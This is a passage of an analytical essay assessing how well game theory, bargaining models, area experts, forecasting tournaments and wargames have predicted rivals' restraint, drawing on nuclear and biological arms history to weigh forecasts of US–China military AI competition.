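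These are reasonable answers, but Scott Armstrong was not a neutral judge. He had long recommended role-playing and supplied four of the six original conflicts. He expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so he got the journal editor's permission to promise it would be accepted if Green responded reasonably to their concerns. He himself suggested that someone who believed in game theory should repeat the study.

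*Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green's reply to the commentators, argues that none of their concerns threatens the case for preferring role-playing. That seems right for the quick judgments Green tested. Neither study had specialists forecast the behavior of a country they knew, so the studies don't show whether a China expert would have been more accurate than the students.

### The CIA's test of a bargaining model

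Bueno de Mesquita's model, which calculates how actors with different positions, influence and priorities will bargain, has had a more demanding test. Stanley Feder, a former senior CIA analyst, says the agency compared the model's forecasts with those of its own analysts on scores of issues before the events happened. In a 2007 profile republished by the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita was a senior fellow, Feder said the model was accurate 90 percent of the time.

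According to Bueno de Mesquita, Feder found that the model and the analysts both pointed in the right direction about 90 percent of the time, but that the model was more precise. Feder compared forecasting to archery, where an arrow can hit the target without hitting the bull's-eye, and credited the model with a bull's-eye about 60 percent of the time and the analysts with half as many. Green had used Feder's figures to argue that the model and the analysts did equally well, and Bueno de Mesquita objected that this left out the bull's-eyes.

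Feder complained that the analysts' forecasts were vague even when they were right. If Beijing ended up at 60 on the earlier 100-point scale for a Chinese pledge on human control of force, an analyst who had written that China would "accept some limits" would be right, and so would a model that had given 58, but only the model could have scored a bull's-eye. Part of the gap between the models and the analysts may therefore reflect how analysts write, and an agency could reduce it by requiring them to give numbers.

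The analysts also supplied all the model's data, so the model's forecasts were not independent of theirs. Feder reports that when the two disagreed, the model proved right, which suggests that the calculation added accuracy. But outsiders can't check how often that happened. The CIA has declassified some of the questions but not the years in which it asked them. The published figures come from Feder, who used the model at the agency, and from Bueno de Mesquita, whose firm charged at least $50,000 for a project.

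In one of the model's best-known successes, much of the answer came from the experts who supplied its data. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini died, as they did from 1989. The Hoover profile calls Rafsanjani an obscure junior cleric and says that Iran experts denounced the forecast. But the website *Criticism of Bueno de Mesquita's Theories* (2011) cites a November 1982 New York Times report that most politicians in Tehran expected three men to take over, including Khamenei and Rafsanjani, whom it described as "the most able politician". The model's experts gave Rafsanjani's group 11.3 percent of all influence and Khamenei 10.7 percent, but gave only 0.1 percent to Ayatollah Montazeri, the designated heir.

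The same critic found a failed forecast from February 2011, when Bueno de Mesquita said in an interview that the Arab uprisings were unlikely to spread to oil-rich countries such as Saudi Arabia and Libya. Libya's uprising had begun by the end of that month.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasts, criticized hit rates more generally, because a forecaster who says every day that it won't rain in Phoenix will nearly always be right, and one who always predicts war will never miss a war. Scores therefore need to be compared with those of a simple rule. Bueno de Mesquita accepted the challenge and compared his forecasts of democracy in about 100 countries, described earlier, with the rule that nothing changes after 1980.

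On a 100-point scale, the model's average error for 1981 to 1990 was 16 points, and the no-change rule's was 8. The model was more accurate than the rule in the 1990s (20 points against 26), and by a wider margin from 2001 to 2008 (19 against 29). Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the model predicted changes too early, and that the end of the Cold War brought events into line with its forecasts. That may be good enough for planning over decades, but a government deciding this year whether to speed up its AI program needs to know what its rival will do in the next few years, and the no-change rule had half the model's error in the first decade. The model also relied on a rule published in 2009, after the period tested.

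### Rival models of European Union decisions

The European Union offers a better test, because it makes many decisions and researchers can interview people who took part. According to the Hoover profile, an early study of 21 decisions found Bueno de Mesquita's model 97 percent accurate. In 2006 Robert Thomson and co-authors published a much larger comparison, in which several groups of modelers used the same expert estimates to forecast the outcomes of 162 disputed issues. Some models dealt with voting rules and others with vote trading or threats. Christopher Achen found that none clearly beat the weighted average of the governments' positions.

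Bueno de Mesquita later ran his newer model on the same data. The table gives the average error on a 100-point scale, with the median error in brackets. The weighted median is the position with half of the total weight on either side.

| Issues | Newer model | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with expert estimates of flexibility | 8.9 (7.7) | 11.8 (12.5) | 29.4 (20.0) |
| 37 with no earlier policy to fall back on | 16.9 (8.2) | 19.4 (8.6) | 19.8 (5.0) |
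| All 162 | 22.8 (12.7) | 22.5 (14.4) | 28.2 (20.0) |

Across all 162 issues, the model and the weighted average were about equally accurate. The model was more accurate in the smaller groups of issues. Bueno de Mesquita argues that those groups are the fair test, because his model assumes hard bargaining, while governments that can fall back on an existing policy tend to cooperate. The argument is plausible, but he made it after the outcomes were known. The table also implies that on the other 125 issues, the weighted average's error was about one point smaller than the model's.

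The second row may still be somewhat encouraging for an analyst of military AI, since the United States and China also have no earlier policy on most of these questions. The gain in that row was 2.5 points, whereas in the invented example of four Chinese actors, misjudging the leadership's position by 20 points moved the forecast by more than 8. If the European results are any guide, a better estimate of what Xi wants would improve the forecast more than a better bargaining model would.

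Such contests can also mislead about which model is best. Bueno de Mesquita's older model won a comparison on European data in 1994 but lost to alternatives in 2006. He replaced it with a newer version, which he reported as the winner in 2011, but by then another group had a model that might beat it. Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt argue in *Racing Horses* that political scientists often design these contests poorly and can declare the wrong winner.

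### Experts inside and outside their own field

Tetlock tested the people whom governments consult. Over about two decades, he asked some 280 experts on politics and economics to estimate the probability of various outcomes, for example that a government would fall, or that a country's defense spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that, on average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

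Specialists were not clearly more accurate in the region they studied, and expertise raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock had them forecast both for that region and for regions they knew only as well-informed readers. *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of the study, explains that neither years of experience nor working in their own field separated the good forecasters from the bad.

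Accuracy did depend on how forecasters reasoned. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes changed their minds more readily and could see the case for outcomes they didn't expect. They did better on both of Tetlock's measures, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and they discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. The worst results came from hedgehogs making long-range forecasts in their own field, where they knew enough to explain away evidence that didn't fit their theory.

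This finding favors neither modelers nor area specialists. A modeler who sees a prisoner's dilemma in every rivalry is a hedgehog, and so is a China specialist who explains every Chinese decision by *weiqi* or Leninism. Johnston, who finds several strategic cultures in China, reasons more like a fox.

Bueno de Mesquita objects that Tetlock chose people for what they knew about a subject and hardly tested people trained in theory and method. He thinks the study supports using experts only to supply a model's inputs. The European results partly support this, since plain averages of expert estimates did well there, but they don't support the further claim that the choice of model matters a great deal.

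Tetlock's questions were also broad. A well-read outsider may predict as well as a specialist whether a government will survive, because the main facts are in the newspapers. Whether the PLA will let a drone attack without an operator depends on rules and habits that few outsiders know. Specialists might have a larger advantage on questions like that, but Tetlock's results can't show whether they do.

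Tetlock also criticizes game theory. He cites a contest in which the Financial Times asked readers to choose a number from 0 to 100, with a trip on Concorde for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone else chose at random, the average would be 50 and the best answer about 33. But if everyone works that out, the best answer is about 22, then about 15, and so on down to 0, the only Nash equilibrium. The real answer was around 18. Bueno de Mesquita replies that readers wanted to win the trip, and that a clever reader would have avoided 0 because many others might choose it and share the prize. He may be right, but he offered this explanation after seeing the result. A government that has to guess what its rival expects of it faces the same difficulty as the readers. Even if they had all known the theory, they could still have not known how far the others would take it.

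### Forecasting tournaments

If the way people reason affects their accuracy, they might be able to learn to forecast better. From 2011, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies funded tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. Some participants were consistently more accurate than others. They tended to score higher on reasoning tests and to be more open-minded, and they updated their forecasts more often. They also knew more about politics, so knowledge seems to help, at least among people who use it well.

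Organizers scored these forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the gap between the probability and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that training in probability improved scores by around 10 percent, which would lower an average of 0.20 to 0.18. The best forecasters started as a generalist would, with the base rate, meaning how often such things happen in general. Only then did they consider what was special about the case, as a country specialist would.

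The tournaments also show that specialists lose accuracy when they avoid numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts to the categories behind common phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. An adviser who thinks there is a 64 percent chance of Chinese restraint but writes only "likely" leaves out information that could affect the decision. In the 2025 RAND model with a shared cost of 25, Washington's best choice changes at 64 percent.

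It is harder to say how intelligence agencies compare with such forecasters. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on an internal prediction market, where staff from across the US intelligence agencies could bet on the answers. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so experienced analysts who had not joined the market read them and estimated the probabilities the writers had meant. The market's forecasts were more accurate than these estimates.

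A published commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, disputes that conclusion. Traders in the market could give exact numbers, which traditional reports don't allow, and report writers face much more pressure to answer for their mistakes. The commentary cites earlier research in which forecasts that mattered more for policy were more underconfident. An analyst who thinks an event is 90 percent likely may write something that readers take to mean 70 percent.

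Tetlock's experts erred in the opposite direction, toward overconfidence, so a policymaker can't correct forecasts by discounting them all by the same amount. A policymaker should probably discount a television commentator's certainty that China will race, but when an official report calls the same outcome "likely", the probability may be higher than the word suggests.

### From nurses' pay to military AI

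Role-playing would be harder to apply to a rivalry between two governments than to the conflicts Green tested, even if Scott Armstrong is right that it works because it reproduces the back-and-forth between the parties. Green's role-players started from an accurate account of the conflict. The nurses' chief negotiators cooperated with the research, and their side considered the description fair. For most of the conflicts, the researchers also wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict was over. Nobody can write such a description of what Xi and the Central Military Commission are arguing about now, and the decision they reach may not be on anyone's list. The European models had a similar advantage, because experts could find out what each government wanted.

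A single case is also too few to show which method is more accurate. Suppose role-players are right 62 percent of the time and game theorists 31 percent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. After one decision, there is a 43 percent chance that only the role-players were right and a 12 percent chance that only the theorists were. The rest of the time, both would be right or both wrong, so a single race to AGI could easily make the worse method look as good or better. Erev, Roth and colleagues make a related point about experiments on game theory. One well-chosen example can prove that a theory sometimes fails, but it can't show how useful the theory is in general.

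According to *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018), experts learn to forecast well when they know the situation and get good feedback on their accuracy. Election forecasters get a clear result on a known date, but someone who forecasts that China will keep people in command of its weapons may wait decades to learn whether they were right, and secrecy may prevent them from ever finding out.

Analysts can get faster feedback by asking smaller questions, such as whether Beijing will sign a particular declaration by December. Tournament organizers relied on such questions. A good record on them would show that an analyst follows Chinese politics closely, but not necessarily that the analyst can foresee what the leadership would do if it thought AGI was a year away. Even small questions can be settled only if the evidence is still available, and the PLA's procurement requests from 2023 and 2024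 are no longer online.

Base rates are also harder to find for AI than for elections or coups. To estimate how often rivals hold back from a powerful technology, an analyst has to decide which past cases count. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and precision-guided missiles would yield different rates, and choosing among them requires some theory of how AI resembles each.

Many country specialists write scenarios instead of forecasts. According to *Comparing Political Futures*, this approach has become common in area studies over the past two decades, and its users say they are describing several possible futures, not predicting any of them. Scenarios can prepare a government for surprises, which are common. According to Cato Unbound, many organizations published forecasts for 2011, but none is known to have foreseen even one of the three biggest events of that year's first half. But a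 set of scenarios that includes both a race and a moratorium can't turn out wrong, so it can't be used to test whether the specialist understands China.

Finally, a forecast about military AI may change the outcome it predicts, whereas Green's forecasters had no effect on the nurses. Suppose one analyst tells Washington that China has an 80 percent chance of fielding a certain autonomous weapon, and another says 30 percent. Washington believes the first and offers Beijing a deal, and China never fields the weapon. The first analyst gets a worse Brier score than the second (0.64 against 0.09), but may have been right about what China would have done without the deal. Analysts can partly avoid this problem by making separate forecasts for what China will do with a deal and without one, though only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored.

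## How well did each approach foresee restraint in nuclear and biological arms?

Forecasts about nuclear and biological weapons are easier to check than forecasts about military AI, because the decisions are in the past and some of the people who made them have since talked about them. But few of the old forecasts came from solving a mathematical model of a game. Most general forecasts were what O'Neill called proto-game theory, which argued that any rational state in a certain position would want a certain thing. The record therefore tests that style of reasoning more than it tests mathematical game theory.

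### What Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war

Once two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, extra missiles should make neither safer. By this reasoning, a rational Soviet Union would have accepted rough parity with the United States, tolerated its own vulnerability and stopped building once it had enough. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, thought Soviet leaders did accept parity, because more weapons would not necessarily let them do more.

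Country specialists disagreed. Raymond Garthoff, who studied Soviet military thought, argued that Soviet leaders saw mutual deterrence as stable and as the best protection against nuclear war. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, wrote that Soviet leaders expected the better-prepared country to win such a war. Pipes was a prominent member of Team B, a group of outside experts who saw secret files in 1976 and wrote a rival to the official intelligence estimate.

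Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, tried to find out who had been right. He had trained as a Soviet specialist in the US Army and worked among Washington's analysts in the 1980s. From 1990 he interviewed former Soviet generals, weapons designers and Communist Party officials, asking them the same questions and keeping them apart where he could. The table compares some of their answers with what Americans had believed.

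| Question | American views at the time | What the Soviet officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Did Moscow accept parity? | Brown: yes. James Schlesinger, an earlier defense secretary: no | No, it sought superiority |
| Did it accept mutual vulnerability? | Garthoff: yes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security advisor: no | It accepted deterrence, but never saw vulnerability as desirable |
| Did it expect to win a nuclear war? | Team B: yes. Schlesinger: no | No |
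| Would American restraint slow its missile building? | Carter's officials: divided | Probably not |

The deterrence argument was wrong mainly because it assumed that the balance would not change. Soviet planners estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. If parity can turn into inferiority within a few years, a rational state may want a lead as insurance. A modeler who let the balance shift over time could have predicted this, but only by knowing how quickly Soviet planners thought it was shifting.

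Fear of catastrophe didn't stop the Soviet buildup either. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) includes a parallel study, led by Hines for a Pentagon contractor, in which a general describes a 1972 exercise. Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of their industry. Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button, and checked that it was definitely an exercise. The same leaders kept adding missiles for years. In the RAND model's terms, their *c* was enormous, but they thought a strong arsenal reduced the danger.

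Nearly everyone in Washington missed another reason for the buildup. By the mid-1970s Brezhnev was too ill to govern, and the heads of the defense industry had more say than the General Staff over which weapons the country produced. They delivered more missiles than the armed forces had asked for, and when someone proposed cuts, they objected that workers would lose their jobs. Hines concludes that the buildup would probably have continued whatever the United States did. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the contractor's study, doubted that the industrialists had so much power. But the industrialists agreed that the military often lost these arguments, so the evidence doesn't come only from retired generals, who might well blame industry for the waste.

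Hines doesn't blame American specialists for missing all this, which they could not have known at the time, but he does blame them for treating the Soviet leadership as unanimous and for using statements from the 1950s and 1960s as evidence of policy in the 1980s. In 1969 the Soviet Defense Council decided to build forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. The defense minister, Andrei Grechko, signed the decision but then delayed protected silos and mobile missiles for years because he preferred to spend the money on more first-strike missiles. Analysts could therefore find good evidence that Moscow wanted to strike first or that it wanted to deter, depending on whether they quoted Grechko or his colleagues. When the protected silos finally appeared, many Americans took them as preparation for fighting a nuclear war.

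Team B called mirror-imaging perhaps the gravest source of error in the official estimates. Hines thinks its members made the same error, since the Soviet strategy they described closely resembled the one they wanted for the United States. A senior American strategist admitted to him that frustration with Washington's reliance on deterrence had influenced how he and others portrayed the Soviets.

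On balance, senior officials read Soviet intentions better than the experts did. They looked at the data themselves and listened to the few Soviet specialists whose interpretations they found sensible. This is some evidence that country knowledge helped, but only for people who could tell which specialists to believe. General reasoning led to the correct prediction that Soviet leaders would try hard to avoid nuclear war, but also to the mistaken one that they would stop building weapons.

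Snyder's argument that Soviet beliefs ruled out a limited nuclear war was fairly accurate, since Soviet officers doubted that such a war could stay limited. But by 1982 the General Staff had accepted limited nuclear use within Europe, and it hid this from the Americans to keep the threat of a massive response believable. An analyst who relied on official doctrine would have missed the change.

The interviews also cover a decision about handing control to machines. Soviet engineers designed a system called Dead Hand in case an American strike killed the leadership. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis, and if sensors then detected the light, shock or radiation of nuclear explosions, it would launch missiles that broadcast firing orders to the rest of the arsenal. Hines suggests that the generals doubted whether the political leaders could decide in the few minutes available. Someone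 who knew how closely the Party guarded its authority might have forecast that it would never accept such a device, but the fear of losing control was also a reason to build it.

Even the participants disagree about whether the Soviet Union deployed the automatic trigger. Two officials said it did, a third said the military leadership rejected it, and General Andrian Danilevich, Hines's most valued source, said work stopped because the device was too dangerous and unreliable. Hines could not check their memories against documents because Soviet archives for the period after 1963 were almost entirely closed to him.

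### A treaty that one side broke

Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, along with nuclear arms control, to show that rivals who recognize a shared danger can agree to hold back. The convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, is an awkward example because the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons program, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. Both countries faced the danger of a man-made epidemic, so that danger can't by itself explain why the United States gave up the weapons and the Soviet Union cheated.

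Abraham and colleagues have a stronger case when they ask for verification. The convention set up no inspections, so a state that still wanted biological weapons had little to fear from signing. Their model gives no way to tell which of the two governments still wanted them.

Country knowledge might, in principle, have helped with that. Hines's interviews are about nuclear forces, but they describe a state whose official policy and actual preparations often contradicted each other. Anyone who knew how Grechko had treated the decision he signed in 1969 would have had reason to be wary of a Soviet signature in 1972. However, outsiders learned of his conduct only after the Cold War, and such warnings are easy to find once the outcome is known.

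Secret programs also make it hard to learn from the absence of evidence. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent estimate that Moscow is cheating and assumes that a cheating state has a 10 percent chance of being caught each year. After ten years without evidence of cheating, the estimate is still 26 percent. If the annual chance of being caught were 50 percent, the estimate would fall to about 0.1 percent. Two analysts could therefore see the same lack of evidence and reach very different conclusions, depending on how easy they thought it was to hide a biological weapons program.

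The treaty is evidence against any forecast of restraint based on shared danger alone. It gives some support to models in which restraint depends on whether cheating can be detected, though they would have predicted only that cheating was possible.

### China's small arsenal

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and then kept a small force for decades. *Analyzing China's nuclear posture* summarizes a 2010 study by Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, who argued that the force stayed small because China wanted to be able to retaliate hard enough to deter an attack. This took far fewer weapons than trying to destroy an enemy's arsenal.

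Analysts who reasoned from the balance of power did not expect China's nuclear restraint to last. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press predicted that growing American capabilities would push China toward a larger and more offensive force. Austin Long and Brendan Green later wrote that China, if it resembled earlier rising powers, would not accept decisive nuclear inferiority forever. They had some reason to worry about Beijing's reaction. According to Brookings (2019), even the Obama administration avoided describing its relationship with China as mutual assured destruction, and the United States sought weapons to limit the damage China could do in a nuclear war.

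Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, rejected the forecasts of a more offensive China. They read Chinese military texts, including more than sixty articles from a journal on foreign armed forces, and interviewed Chinese experts. They concluded that China would keep its strategy of retaliation and its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, though it would leave some doubt about how the pledge applied if the United States attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. They expected a modest expansion. The interview们' estimate they found most plausible was that the force able to reach the United States might grow to 100 or 200 missiles. They put the forecast more bluntly in their policy brief for the Belfer Center, writing that China was "unlikely to dramatically increase" its force.

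China's arsenal grew rapidly from about 2020. The forecasters who expected modest growth were wrong, even though they knew the Chinese sources far better than most of those who disagreed with them.

Their evidence had weak points, which they mostly acknowledged. They could not interview planners or operators from China's missile force. They took Xi Jinping's 2012 description of that force as a sign of continuity because it echoed earlier leaders, but Party leaders repeat set phrases for many reasons. One of the military texts they used recommended letting different people "speak with different voices" to strengthen deterrence, so the debate they studied may have been partly for show.

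Their account of China's aims may still have been right. One interviewee thought at least ten Chinese missiles had to be able to get through American defenses. If China plans on ten and expects those defenses to stop 40, it needs 50 missiles to survive a first strike. It then has to build 100 if it expects to lose half its force in that strike, 250 if it expects to lose 80 percent, and 500 if it expects to lose 90 percent. The goal is the same in each case, but a change in China's beliefs about American weapons can make the arsenal it needs five times as large.

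There are signs of such a change in the Chinese writings from 2017 to 2022 that CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) examined. They suggest that new military technology had made China less confident that it could deter an attack. Some appeared after the arsenal had begun to grow, however, so their authors may have been justifying a decision already made. Cunningham and Fravel had also identified the right pressures, reporting that Chinese planners expected American missile defenses and long-range conventional weapons to affect the size of the arsenal. But they did not calculate how far the arsenal would have to grow if those pressures got worse.

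China's aims may also have changed. *Chinese Approaches to Nuclear Warfighting*, which reasons from the distribution of power among states, argues that China had already moved in practice toward being able to fight a limited nuclear war. Counting missiles can't settle this, because a larger force would suit the old aims as well as the new ones.

The general forecasts got the direction right but not the timing. Lieber and Press made theirs some 14 years before the rapid growth of China's arsenal, and no particular date could prove wrong a forecast that China won't accept inferiority forever. Preparing for a huge Chinese arsenal by 2010 would have wasted money, but a planner who relied on the specialists in 2015 would have been unprepared a few years later. The specialists' account of China's goal and the generalists' account of the pressure it faced would have been more useful together.

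### The nuclear states that never appeared

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (quoted in U.S. News). By 1975 only six countries had tested a nuclear weapon, and nine have them now. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found them persistently inaccurate and mostly too pessimistic, the independent experts' forecasts more so than the agencies'.

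Many who warned of a wave of nuclear proliferation reasoned as if every state were in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that goes without the bomb while its rival builds one is less safe, so it builds one too, and then its neighbors do the same. But no such wave followed India's test in 1974, the exposure of Israel's arsenal in 1986, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 or North Korea's test in 2006. *Predicting Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), by a writer who admits to having sometimes given such warnings, says the record gives them especially little support where the countries have close ties to the United States. A rational-choice model can easily accommodate this, because an ally that trusts American protection gains less from its own bomb and might lose the protection by building one.

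Etel Solingen and Jacques Hymans looked for causes within each country. Solingen, who compared East Asia with the Middle East, argued that leaders whose supporters depend on trade and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons because a weapons program would scare off trading partners and investors. Hymans argued that few leaders want the bomb, and that those who do tend to combine fear of a foreign enemy with intense pride in their nation's ability to stand up to it.

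These arguments could be used for forecasting, because an analyst could classify a government's supporters or a leader's view of the nation before the government decides, and someone else could check the classification. Each argument also belongs to both approaches, since it applies a general theory using detailed research on particular countries. But Solingen and Hymans published in the 2000s, after the main outcomes they explained were known.

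Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, found serious problems in the research on why states seek nuclear weapons. Researchers often overlooked prestige and the power of bureaucracies, or used poor measures. Even the date a state went nuclear can be uncertain. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, called it peaceful, and tested weapons openly in 1998. India therefore took either 10 or 34 years to answer China's 1964 test, depending on which Indian test a researcher counts.

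A cruder method, predicting every year that no new country would build nuclear weapons, would have beaten most of these forecasters. Since Kennedy spoke, six more countries have built them by the usual count, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. The method would have been right in about nine years out of ten, but it would have missed all six countries. This record is strong evidence against the cascade argument, but it doesn't show that country specialists could have named the six in advance.

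### Choosing cases by how they ended

Advocates of an AI treaty can cite the many countries that never built nuclear weapons, and opponents can cite the Soviet biological weapons program. Because each side has chosen its case by the outcome, even an accurate history of that case can mislead a forecaster.

Studying only the rivalries that ended in restraint can exaggerate how well fear predicts it. Suppose that rivals held back in five of 20 rivalries over dangerous new weapons, and that leaders were frightened of the weapon in all five, but also in 12 of the 15 that turned into races. A researcher who studied only the first five might conclude that fear produces restraint, even though restraint followed in only five of the 17 rivalries where leaders were frightened, or 29 percent. The Soviet leaders of 1972 would belong to the group that was frightened but kept building weapons.

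The Soviet and Chinese cases are famous partly because they surprised people, and people write much less about years in which a government did what everyone expected. Counting how many famous cases each approach got right would therefore be a poor measure of its usual accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cases based on what forecasters could see at the time. For example, they could include every occasion when two rivals could both build a weapon that frightened them.

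### Where AI differs

Satellites could photograph missile silos, which made nuclear arsenals easier to count than biological ones, but the count didn't show what the missiles were for. Soviet officers saw that American silos were close together and too poorly protected to survive an attack, and took this as evidence that the United States meant to strike first. A large data center is also hard to hide, but its purpose is even harder to tell from outside. That makes AI more like biology, where a laboratory might be making vaccines or weapons.

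Civilian uses of AI also change the incentives. A country that forgoes nuclear weapons gives up little that its businesses want. Abraham and colleagues expect AGI to transform health care, science and education, so a country that holds back on AI might give up a great deal. This could reverse Solingen's argument, because the coalitions that had reason to oppose a bomb, those that depend on trade and investment, may be the ones that most want advanced AI. An analyst who applied the nuclear lesson to AI unchanged could forecast restraint from the governments most likely to race. A treaty limited to military uses would restrict those coalitions less, but would be harder to verify.

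Forecasters of nuclear forces also had more time to correct their mistakes than forecasters of military AI have. Soviet leaders accepted in 1969 that they should be able to launch their missiles while under attack, but they could not do so until 1979, so an analyst who misread the decision had most of a decade to notice. Comparable weapons systems took 10 to 15 years to develop. AI companies can release several new models a year, and a government can put one to military use without building anything as conspicuous as a silo. A forecast like Lieber and Press's, which got the direction right but was some 14 years early, would be far less useful for AI.

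## Can wargames and language models stand in for a foreign government?

Analysts can forecast a rival's decision by having someone act it out, rather than by calculating it or asking a specialist. In a wargame, people play governments and make choices as a crisis unfolds. Researchers now give these roles to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can play thousands of games cheaply. Green's role-players forecast better than game theorists did, but they had accurate briefings, which nobody can give a player who represents Xi Jinping.

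### How a wargame yields a forecast

The designer of a wargame decides which roles exist, what each player knows, which moves are allowed and how to settle their results. Settling results is called adjudication. For instance, if one team hacks another's laboratory, an umpire or a table of probabilities determines the damage.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a four-to-five-hour board game about the AI race. Typically, four teams play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Because companies have their own teams, the game, unlike most of the game-theoretic models, doesn't treat a country as a single player.

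To get a probability, a designer would have to run the same game many times. Suppose the team playing China sabotages an American data center in 6 games out of 10. That suggests a 60 percent chance, but with so few games the true rate could be from about 26 to 88 percent. The players' rate also applies to Beijing only if they choose as Chinese leaders would.

Wargame designers usually don't claim that their games can stand in for a foreign government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, recommends games for exploring a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter. RAND offers only "initial observations and hypotheses" from the first plays of Breakwater, a game about the US-China AI race. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game is meant to explore when a competitor might use cyberattacks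 or military force to slow its rival, and how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks it will take. The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on the answers to both questions. Tsunami, an earlier RAND game, covers the broader question of how national leaders might handle the arrival of AGI (RAND, *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025).

### Who plays the rival?

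In several games about AI, nobody plays China. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put ten to 16 people in a room for two hours, usually as the US president's senior security advisers. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025), the players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" describes seven later games in the series, run between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China stirs up American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. The designers wrote China's actions into all of these games, so the results are not evidence that Beijing would act that way.

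These exercises are better evidence about American decisions than about Chinese ones. In Two Moonshots, players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. They disagreed about *A* − *B* and *c*, the two quantities that matter most in the 2025 RAND model. In another scenario, which Smith and colleagues ran four times, a huge cyberattack hits the United States. The players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control.

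The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) also scripted the rival's moves, but did so to test how knowing about a rival's military AI affects players' decisions. In early 2023 it recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security and split them at random into two groups. Both played "Green State" in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, "Purple State". Only one group knew how advanced Purple's military AI was. Everything else was the same, so any difference in play should have come from that information.

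In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no significant difference between the groups. In discussion, the players who didn't know about Purple's AI wanted more diplomatic contact to learn about it. CSIS takes the result as evidence against the view that AI makes crises inherently more likely to escalate. But 29 players are too few to rule out even quite large effects. If half of a group of 14 and 80 percent of a group of 15 favored some response, a standard test would miss the difference more than half the time. Because the countries were invented, the game excluded the players' opinions of China, but also anything a China specialist might have known.

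There is some evidence that it matters who plays the rival in a wargame. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed simulation from the 2010s with Chinese participants. During a dispute between China and the Philippines, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing. The move alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now harder to hit and ideally placed to launch attacks.

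Both readings are consistent with Bayes's rule. Suppose each side initially sees a 50 percent chance that the United States is preparing to attack. If a restrained government would move the carrier with probability 0.6 and an attacker with probability 0.2, the move lowers the estimated chance of an attack to 25 percent. If those probabilities are swapped, the move raises it to 75 percent. The American players misjudged the probabilities their Chinese counterparts were using, and an American team playing China might well have made the same mistake.

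That is one episode, and the Chinese participants were not China's leaders. They may also have had reasons to make an American move look dangerous in a game the US military had paid for. A better test would run the same scenario many times, with Chinese participants in some games, American China specialists in others, and Americans with no expertise on China in the rest.

### Language models as national leaders

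The CIA has built a tool that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

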